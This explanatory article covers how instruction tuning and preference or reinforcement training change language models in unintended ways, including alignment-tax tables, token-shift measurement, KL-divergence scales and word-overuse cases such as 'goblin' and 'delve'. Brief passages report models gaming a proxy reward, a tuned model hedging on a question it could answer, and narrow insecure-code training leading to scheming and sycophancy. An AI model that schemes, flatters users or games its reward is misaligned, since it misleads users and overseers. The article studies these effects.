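# Unintended behaviour changes from instruction tuning, and how they vary with model size

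## What instruction tuning does and what counts as an unintended change

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At this stage it makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further to answer requests helpfully. They first train it on example instructions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning, and then usually on people's preferences between responses or on problems with checkable answers. This further training also has unintended effects, such as changes in the model's word choice, how readily it hedges, the language it replies in, and its scores on tasks the new examples didn't cover.

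### From text predictor to assistant

A model works on tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character, from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit, z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

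*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives an example in which a model, after the words "The study found that", might assign a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and ever smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities always sum to one, so training that makes one token more likely must make others less likely.

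Pretraining shows the network real text and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to reduce its surprise at each next token, measured as −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. The result is a base model, which continues text. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the standard example. When asked for the capital of France, a base model that has learned the capital may still ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering, because in its training data one quiz question tends to follow another.

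All the training after this point goes under the name post-training. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, normally comes first. For an instruction x and an example response made of tokens r₁ to rₙ, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −(1/n) · [ log p(r₁ | x) + log p(r₂ | x, r₁) + … + log p(rₙ | x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁) ]

This is the pretraining loss with the instruction tokens left out of the sum. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for a whole dataset that divides by the total number of response tokens, so a 500-token response carries a hundred times the weight of a five-token one. Datasets vary widely in size. OpenAI used about 13,000 training prompts for InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, while the 3-billion-parameter model in *Instella* (2025) was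 trained for three passes over 2.3 million instruction–response pairs.

Preference tuning adds judgements about which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict those rankings as a score r(x, y), and the language model then practises on prompts and shifts towards whatever scores well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, maximised the average of

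r(x, y) − β · log[ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

over responses y that the model itself produced. Here p is the model in training, p₀ a frozen copy from before this stage, and β the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the copy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same end from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop.

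The averaged log-ratio in that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln[ P(i) / Q(i) ]

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the context is "This finding is". The following figures for a base model and a tuned model are invented.

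| Next token | Base (Q) | Tuned (P) | P · ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| important | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.183 |
| crucial | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.877 |
| new | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.110 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.584 |

Identical distributions would have a divergence of zero. The divergence also depends on direction, and from Q to P it is 0.537. It measures only the size of the change. If "new" and "crucial" traded places in both columns, the sum would still be 0.584, although the model would now be overusing a different word.

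The last common stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a program computes the reward, for example by running tests on code or matching a mathematical result. JetBrains-style coding models suit this method well.

 

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model. Its developers chose program-checked rewards over RLHF because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous correctness check, and a learned reward model would only have added noise. Some developers depart from the usual order of stages. The training run in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) puts DPO last, after five rounds of reinforcement learning, so that those rounds cannot erode what the model learns from DPO. Below, "tuned model" means a model after instruction tuning, with or without the later stages.

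### Why side effects are possible

The instruction-tuning loss counts every response token equally, so it does not separate the point of an example from its incidental features. If most of the example responses open with a courteous sentence, use bullet points and run to 300 words, the loss falls when the model makes these features more probable, just as it falls when the model gets the facts right. The model can learn length because it is also trained to predict the token that marks the end of a response.

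Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that this loss leads models to overfit to common response patterns. They tested alternatives by training 525 models, one for each combination of 35 prompt and response token weightings and 15 model-dataset pairs. The conventional setting never had the best average score, but this is weak support for their suspicion because any one of 35 settings would come first only about once in 35 times by chance. Full weight on response tokens, which they suspect causes the overfitting, was part of the best setting in 18 of 75 comparisons, compared with about 13 if the best settings were spread evenly. The loss formula shows that models can pick up incidental patterns, but how much they do so has to be measured directly.

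Training on a reward has its own side effects, because the model learns whatever raises the score. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and went through the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues had told the people ranking responses to reward epistemic humility. They suspect that this led those people to favour responses that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference. Program-checked rewards have the same weakness when the check is a proxy for the real goal. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

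Then there are the weights, which all inputs share. A training step moves them a small distance η down the slope of the loss. For any other input x′ and response y′, including ones that appear nowhere in the training data, the step changes the model's log-probability by approximately

−η · ∇log p(y′ | x′) · ∇loss

where ∇ denotes the direction in weight space along which a quantity rises fastest. The product is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular, and ordinary training does nothing to arrange that. Spillover of this kind can be welcome. More than 96% of the InstructGPT training data was in English, yet the model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code. It could also be a nuisance: given a request in Swedish for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote the story mostly in English and left the frog as a "groda". Ouyang and colleagues picked these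 prompts to illustrate the behaviour and kept no count of how often it happened.

The KL penalty limits these changes less than one might expect. In InstructGPT, it measures distance from the instruction-tuned model, so it does not reverse changes that instruction tuning already made. It also applies only to responses to the training prompts. Some developers leave it out. *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture accompanying Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, shows a healthy training run on a 7-billion-parameter model with the penalty's coefficient, β, set to zero.

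### Intended and unintended change

An unintended change is a difference between a base model and the tuned model made from it that the training was not meant to produce. For example, answering the question about France instead of adding more questions is an intended change, while replying in English to a Swedish request is unintended. The distinction depends on what the developers wanted. Measuring the two models cannot reveal this, so anyone applying the distinction has to look at the aims stated in the paper, the model's documentation, and the instructions to the people who ranked responses. Some cases are hard to classify even then. OpenAI wanted its model to show humility, for example, and the tuned model would not give a definite answer to a question about a pumpkin.

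Unintended changes take many forms, and not all are losses. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model that audits training data to consider shifts in persona, style, vocabulary, framing, default formats, factual assumptions and patterns of refusal. Broad misbehaviour caused by deliberately harmful or narrow training data is a different phenomenon. For example, *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) recounts work by Betley and colleagues in which training on insecure code led to scheming and sycophancy.

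Changes can be described at the level of tokens or tasks. A token-level change is a change in the probabilities a model gives to the next token in a fixed context, like the rise of "crucial" from 0.2 to 0.7 in the table above. A task-level change is a difference in scores, choices or habits across whole answers. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) describes a programming case in which a tuned model added unnecessary conditional branches and the code then failed to run. Neither kind of change can be inferred from the other, because many probabilities can move without altering which answer the model gives, and a single different token early in a response can change everything after it.

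### The alignment tax

The best-known term for an unwanted task-level change is "alignment tax", the performance a model loses on other tasks when developers make it a helpful and harmless assistant. In an early use of the term, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a prompt, without any training, reduced models' other abilities. The 4,600-word prompt contained fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant.

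The standard example of the term comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, and found that RLHF lowered scores on SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (questions that require reasoning over a passage, often with numbers), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a story) and French-to-English translation. The results below are for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. "Few-shot" prompts included worked examples, and "zero-shot" prompts did not. Higher scores are better.

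| Task and prompt | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
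| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows the results when the researchers mixed updates on ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data into RLHF, adding a term for the log-probability of that text to the objective. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement-learning episodes. This recovered most of the lost performance and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, and the people rating the model's responses liked them about as well as before. A simpler remedy, strengthening the KL penalty, did not work. When the researchers raised β to 2.0 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times its default, the losses on DROP and SQuAD remained and the reward dropped sharply. This fits the formulas, since the penalty acts on responses to assistant prompts, whereas the added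 term acts directly on the kind of text from which the model learned its earlier abilities.

The RLHF models in the table started from a shorter supervised run than the one that produced the instruction-tuned model in the second column, and that shorter run already included some pretraining text. Subtracting one column from the next therefore does not isolate the effect of a single training stage. On DROP, instruction tuning alone lowered the score by nearly 12 points when the prompt had no worked examples, but did not lower it when the prompt included them. Part of the zero-shot loss may come from the form of the answers, since the score measures overlap with a short reference answer, and a model that still has the ability can lose points for how it words its answer.

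Later work measures the alignment tax from other baselines. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) treats the tax as forgetting and measures it from the instruction-tuned model instead of the base model, which leaves out any loss from instruction tuning itself. In their 3-billion-parameter model, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling as the reward rose, while common-sense question answering first improved and then declined. The size of the tax also depends on the model and the test. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), raising alignment strength from 0 to 2 cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.2 to 65.5, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 57.0 to 54.7. Both models' truthfulness scores rose.

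Since these first reports, the evidence has been mixed on whether smaller models change more than larger ones under the same tuning. Askell and colleagues found that their assistant prompt hurt small models and left large ones about as capable as before. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports "severe" alignment taxes for smaller models after RLHF, and none for models of 13 and 52 billion parameters. InstructGPT shows the opposite pattern on at least one task. RLHF without the pretraining text lowered few-shot SQuADv2 scores by 10.8 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 10.0 for the 6-billion model and 17.8 for the 175-billion model. The largest model had the highest starting score, but its loss was also the largest as a share of that score. The three models were not tuned identically, since OpenAI chose a separate learning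 rate for each in the supervised run before RLHF.

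## Measuring the change token by token

Task scores like those for InstructGPT measure how much performance drops, but not where in an answer the tuned model differs from its base. To find where, researchers run both models on the same text and compare their predictions token by token.

### The procedure

The comparison needs a matched pair, meaning a base model and the tuned model made from it. The tuned model answers a prompt, taking its most probable token at every step (greedy decoding). The base model then receives the same prompt followed by that answer. At each position in the answer, it gives a probability for every possible next token, based on the prompt and the tuned model's tokens up to that point.

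Three numbers are worth recording at each position. The base rank is the place of the tuned model's token in the base model's list of next tokens, ordered from most to least probable. The base probability is the probability the base model gives that token. The third is a divergence between the two models' full distributions, such as the KL divergence. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) sorted positions by base rank into unshifted (rank 1), marginal (rank 2 or 3) and shifted (above 3). This Lin is not the one who measured the alignment tax.

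Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and the tuned model answers "Certainly! The capital is Paris." The figures below are invented.

| Token | Tuned probability | Base probability | Base rank | Class | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 0.60 | 0.0002 | 412 | shifted | 4.44 |
| ! | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 | marginal | 1.15 |
| The | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 | unshifted | 0.33 |
| capital | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 | unshifted | 0.12 |
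| is | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2 | marginal | 0.38 |
| Paris | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 | unshifted | 0.01 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | unshifted | 0.04 |

The last column simplifies the arithmetic by treating the vocabulary as two outcomes, the chosen token and everything else. For "is", that gives 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.38. A real measurement sums over the whole vocabulary, and merging tokens can lower the result but never raise it. Four of the seven positions are unshifted (57%), two are marginal (29%) and one is shifted (14%). "Certainly" accounts for more than two thirds of the total divergence, while the probability of "Paris", the only word that answers the question, hardly changes.

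Base rank discards information. "The" counts as unshifted although its probability doubled, which makes no difference under greedy decoding but does when the software samples tokens at random. KL divergence registers that change but has no upper limit, so a few tokens like "Certainly" can dominate an average. It is also undefined when the base model's probability is zero, as can happen when software keeps only the most probable tokens. For these reasons Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two:

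JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. In the example, the KL divergence at "Certainly" is nearly 12 times that at "is", but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about three times as large (0.27 against 0.09).

KL divergence has one advantage in return, which is that it adds up. Over answers sampled from the tuned model, the expected sum of the per-token values equals the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers:

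KL(tuned‖base) = Σₜ E[ KL(tuned at position t ‖ base at position t) ]

The average E is taken over text that the tuned model writes. A single greedy answer is only one such text, so a careful measurement uses many prompts and preferably several sampled answers to each. Answers differ in length, so token 50 may be at the end of one and in the opening of another. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) handles this by dividing each token's position by the length of its answer and grouping the results into 100 bins.

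### Is tuning superficial?

Lin and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were within the base model's top three. They also compared Llama-2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct were tuned without RLHF. Across the three pairs, they reported that 5 to 7% of tokens were shifted, though the 92.2% figure implies 7.8% for Llama-2's chat version. The shifted tokens were mostly words of style and refusal, such as "However", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry", while the factual content was mostly unshifted. The shift also faded as answers went on. KL divergence fell, and after roughly the first five tokens the tokens' average rank in the base model was below 5.

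Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. As a second argument, Lin and colleagues reported that base models given a general instruction and three example answers in an assistant's style, without further training, matched or beat some tuned models on a benchmark the researchers had built.

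The token counts don't show that most unintended changes are cosmetic, which the strong form of the hypothesis implies. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the same three classes to continued pretraining, in which a model trains on more text rather than learning to be an assistant. Full continued pretraining left 75.59% of positions unshifted and 5.61% shifted in one comparison, and 85.45% and 4.37% in another, which is close to the figures for instruction tuning. A small shifted share can therefore also result from training meant to add knowledge, so it doesn't by itself show that only style has changed.

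A count also gives every token the same weight. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) includes a school problem about a bakery order whose correct total is $204 + $160 + $330 = $694. The base model's top choice differed from the tuned model's correct answer at 15 positions. Most of the differences were in phrasing, like "find" in place of "solve". But one was the first digit of the total, where the base model's top choice was 8 instead of 6, which would have made the answer wrong.

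The same researchers tested how much of tuning's effect a purely superficial change could reproduce. They froze all of a Llama-2 base model except its output layer, which turns internal states into logits, and trained that layer to imitate the tuned model's probabilities. This removed harmful and toxic answers as completely as full tuning had. On average it recovered 78% of the gain in truthfulness but only 58% of the gain in mathematics. The base and tuned models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, and the new output layer removed nearly all of that difference. Later positions were harder to reproduce. The large early shifts therefore seem to be shallow, and the small later ones less so, which counts against reading the fading of the shifts as a sign that tuning changes little after the opening.

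Swapping tokens between two models gives direct evidence that a few tokens can redirect an answer. Meng and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model, with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. One model answered problems from AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, and the other supplied the next token wherever the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token distributions passed a threshold.

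| Model writing the answer | Source of swapped tokens | Swaps per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL version | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL version | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO version | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO version | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

SimpleRL and DAPO are training recipes, and DAPO allows larger changes and produced the stronger model. The base model's tokens were mostly plausible in context, and a reader would often have seen nothing wrong with them. The gain here was intended, but the same mechanism could equally produce an unintended loss.

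Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, obtained a similar effect with instruction-following models. They let a small tuned model supply a word whenever the large base model's top probability fell below a threshold, which affected about 10% of tokens. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 base model solved 6.7% of problems and the tuned 2-billion model solved 4.7%. Together they solved 86%, slightly more than the tuned 27-billion model. This supports the hypothesis in one respect, because a tuned model that does so poorly on the puzzle alone is unlikely to have supplied the ability. It also shows that changing about a tenth of the tokens can greatly improve accuracy.

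Fei and colleagues also found that shifted positions cluster where the base model is unsure. In one of their comparisons, the base model's top probability was below 0.5 at 11% of all positions and at over 80% of the shifted ones. A base rank of 6 therefore needs to be read alongside the base probability, because it may mean very little where the base model spreads its probability evenly over ten openings.

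### What the tuned model's text hides

All counts of the kind described in the previous section have another limitation, because the base model is run only on text the tuned model generated.

On its own, the base model answered the bakery problem with $203, because it added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. None of the 15 shifts shows that mistake, because at those points the base model was reading correct working that it would not have produced. Base models also tend to respond to a question with more questions, and this habit never appears in text that a tuned model wrote.

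The decline in divergence at later positions has the same weakness as evidence. Each later position follows more of the tuned model's text, so low divergence there shows that the base model can continue an answer in that style, but not that it would have started one. The remedy is to run the comparison in the other direction as well, with the base model generating the answer and the tuned model scoring it, and then to compare the two complete answers.

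Whether this evidence refutes the superficiality claim depends on what the claim means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that terms like "knowledge" and "capabilities" were too vague to settle the dispute. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and they let the program use a model's weights without counting them toward its length. The hypothesis then becomes that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Reaching the best scores from a pretrained model could take megabytes or gigabytes, but post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. On this account, the pretrained model already has the ability to a large extent,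 and tuning makes it far easier to access.

That leaves room for large changes in behaviour. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could tell if German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers could distinguish the two well from the models' internal states, but the models' own answers did not. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering their sensitivity (d′, which is zero at chance) by 0.34. But it corrected several base models' wrong answers about whether negated statements were true. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the authorship change arose during instruction tuning and lay in the early layers, far from the output layer that Chen and colleagues retrained. "Superficial" may therefore be a fair description of tuning's effect on knowledge while understating how much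 users will notice.

### Instruction tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Recent comparisons have found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes fewer tokens in a model's output than instruction tuning (SFT) does. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning problems derived from computer programs, using either SFT or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to each problem relative to one another. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same mathematics questions.

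| Study | Measure | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Unshifted positions | 78.9% | 95.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Marginal positions | 15.6% | 4.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Shifted positions | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| Huan and colleagues | KL on mathematics problems | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| Huan and colleagues | KL on general instructions | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| Huan and colleagues | Average rank shift | 10.6 | 0.98 |

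The percentages from Zhang and colleagues describe further training of models that were probably tuned already, rather than the step from base model to assistant. One of the three starting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, had already been fine-tuned, and the names of the other two, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, lack the "-Base" suffix that marks Qwen's purely pretrained models. The amount of training also differed between methods, with about 114,000 examples for SFT and 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

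The experiment by Huan and colleagues is cleaner, since both models started from a true base model, but the two differed in training data as well as training method. The SFT model was trained on solutions written by a larger model and the reinforcement-learning model on its own answers, which may also help explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model produced 158 tokens whose rank had moved, including "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", while the reinforcement-learning model produced 14. These are counts rather than shares, and a model that writes out its reasoning before an email will produce more tokens of every kind. The words themselves are still good evidence of an unintended change, because the training contained only mathematics.

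Meng and colleagues found the same ordering with Qwen2.5-32B. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions after DAPO and more than 98% after SimpleRL, while SFT produced a visibly broader spread. After reinforcement learning, divergence was highest at the start of an answer and rose slightly again at the end, whereas SFT raised it throughout. At about 30% of high-divergence positions, the reinforcement-learning models' top token was also the base model's top token, so a count by base rank would have classed those positions as unshifted.

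These results concern rewards from checkable answers, so they don't support conclusions about RLHF. The only RLHF model in the 2023 comparison, Llama-2's chat version, shifted about as much as the models trained with SFT alone, but it had gone through SFT first.

### How large is a large shift?

A divergence of 0.4 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide a scale for comparison in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They computed the log-probability that each model gave to each of 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text. They then subtracted each model's average and each passage's average, and approximated the KL divergence between two models as half the mean squared difference between their resulting values. They divided this by the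 average passage length to get bits per byte, a unit that does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

| Comparison | KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Same 410-million-parameter model, different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 0.40 (median of 66 pairs) |
| Model before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 (median) |
| Random models of the same type | 0.95 (median) |
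| Random models across all types | 2.2 (median) |

By this measure, a fine-tuned model is typically less than half as far from its parent as from a random model of the same type. The quantization row is a reason to interpret these distances cautiously. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory and isn't intended to change the model's behaviour, yet it moves the probabilities about as far as fine-tuning does.

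The yardstick also covers all kinds of fine-tuning, and it is measured on ordinary text, where an assistant's habits have little chance to appear. It is in bits per byte, so comparing it with per-token results requires a conversion. At four bytes per token, a rough figure for English, 0.40 bits per byte is 1.6 bits per token, or 1.1 in the natural-log units of the worked example. Even after conversion, divergence on a model's own answers measures something different from divergence on passages from the Pile.

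### Errors that invalidate a comparison

Most tuned models expect a chat template, a set of marker tokens around the user's message and the answer. Earlier work that Laubrock cites suggests that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at these markers. If the tuned model gets the template and the base model gets plain text, the measurement mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. Giving both models the template does not fully solve this, because the markers may be new to the base model. Format effects and real tuning both produce a burst of divergence in the first few tokens. One way to separate them is to run the base model with two different formats and measure the divergence between the runs. If it is as large as the divergence between the base and tuned models, the format may be responsible for the latter.

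Base rank is meaningless when the two models use different tokenizers, because one may have a single token for a word that the other builds from two. The mismatch produces enormous base ranks on ordinary words throughout the answer, with no concentration on style or on openings. Encoding the same text with both tokenizers and comparing the sequences of token numbers takes a minute and shows whether they match. If they don't, the comparison has to use larger units. Fei and colleagues used spaces as boundaries when they combined models from different families, and Kishino and colleagues counted in bytes. Even a shared tokenizer may have gained a few markers during tuning, most often the one that ends an answer, and these will appear as shifted simply because they are new.

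The published base model may not be the true parent. Developers sometimes continue pretraining before they tune, or release a base model from a different run, and Kishino and colleagues list incomplete parent information in model documentation as a limitation of their study. If the comparison uses the wrong parent, the shift tends to spread into names, numbers and other content words, and the divergence on ordinary text may approach the 0.95 seen between unrelated models of the same type. A low divergence does not prove parentage, because two copies of a small model trained from different random seeds differed by only about 0.1. If the supposed base model has already been tuned, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, the shift looks too small.

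Instruction data in the pretraining text also makes the measured change smaller, because some of the change happens before the comparison begins. This is harder to rule out, since the base model really is the parent. The sign is a base model that, without any prompting to act as an assistant, answers a bare question, perhaps with a "Certainly!", and then stops. Qwen3-14B-Base, for example, scored 69.2% on a test of following explicit instructions before Huan and colleagues trained it, and 70.0% after reinforcement learning. Instruction-like pretraining data is one possible reason for the high starting score. A small shift in a pair like this correctly measures the last stage of training, but it underestimates how far the finished assistant is from a model trained only on ordinary text.

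## Overused words and less varied answers

Token-by-token comparison shows where tuning has changed a model's probabilities. Users notice the effects as habits, such as overusing a word or telling much the same story each time they ask for a new one. Researchers have traced several of these habits to a stage of training, though not always the same one.

### The goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

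The habit grew with GPT-5.4 and was concentrated in Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

The prompt behind the personality could explain some of this without any help from training, since it told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. So OpenAI also checked the rewards. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained a creature word with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward stood out, the one meant to encourage the Nerdy style. It scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. (That figure gives the direction of the preference, not its size.)

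The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. Such spillover is possible because the model uses the same weights with and without the prompt. The habit could also spread through reused outputs. Developers often take text that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use it as example responses for instruction tuning, and the instruction data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

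OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never launched with that personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, so the habit no longer depended on the personality that produced it. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt telling the model not to mention the creatures.

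The account does not describe repeating the training without the reward, which would have been the direct test. Its evidence is several correlations that are consistent with each other, from the reward scores to the contaminated data. This is still much better evidence than outsiders usually get, because nobody outside the company could have inspected the rewards.

### "Delve" and its relatives

Outside researchers don't have access to the rewards, so they have to compare models from before and after tuning. The best-known attempt began with scientific abstracts, where words like "delve" and "intricate" had suddenly become common. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts from the medical database PubMed for words whose use had risen significantly between 2020 and 2024. They excluded words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as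 "omicron", and kept 50 others. ChatGPT-3.5 used 21 of these words more often in its abstracts than people did in theirs.

The 21 words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so imitation of ordinary text was an unlikely cause. Juzek and Ward searched a collection of regional varieties of English and found no support for the popular theory that "delve" came from the Nigerian English of the people who rated responses. They then measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites, using a per-word score where lower means more predictable. The base model scored about the same on both, at 1.616 for the human abstracts and 1.633 for the rewrites. The chat version scored 1.051 and 0.886, so tuning had made the machine-written abstracts more predictable than the human ones. That difference could come from any feature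 of the abstracts, not just the 21 words.

A second study turned the comparison into a screening procedure. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, took 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, cut each in half, and had the base and Instruct versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 continue the first half. After removing loops and chatty comments, they labelled each word's part of speech, grouped forms such as "delve" and "delves", and ranked the words by how much more often Instruct used them. These are some of the top entries:

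| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |
| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 |

The procedure needs few resources and mostly works. It flagged 814 words, and Instruct also used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors had in the real second halves. But a rate of 0.6 per million is roughly one occurrence in the base model's text, so a percentage increase calculated from it is very unstable. The procedure also flags some topic words. It flagged "radar" because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model kept using the word. The significance test treats each use of a word as independent, but several uses in the same abstract are not. Counting the abstracts that contain a word, instead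 of its uses, would remove many of these false alarms.

The procedure also can't show which stage is responsible, because Llama's Instruct version went through both instruction tuning and preference tuning. Juzek and Ward attribute the overuse to preference tuning, partly because they knew of no evidence implicating instruction tuning. Their argument therefore depends heavily on whether human raters prefer these words.

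Their first attempt to find out, in the 2024 study, was inconclusive. Participants in India showed no significant preference overall, and disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had learned to associate it with ChatGPT. In the second, the researchers had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and threw out any that contained the most notorious words. They then chose 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many flagged words and the other with few. They recruited 400 people in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more flagged words.

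Juzek and Ward report the 52.4% preference rate as highly significant (p < 0.01), but that test again treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its large test statistic (z = 33.2) shows only that the preference rate isn't zero. The model's output implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The experiment therefore suggests a preference but doesn't establish one. In pairs where the wordier version included "nuanced", participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time.

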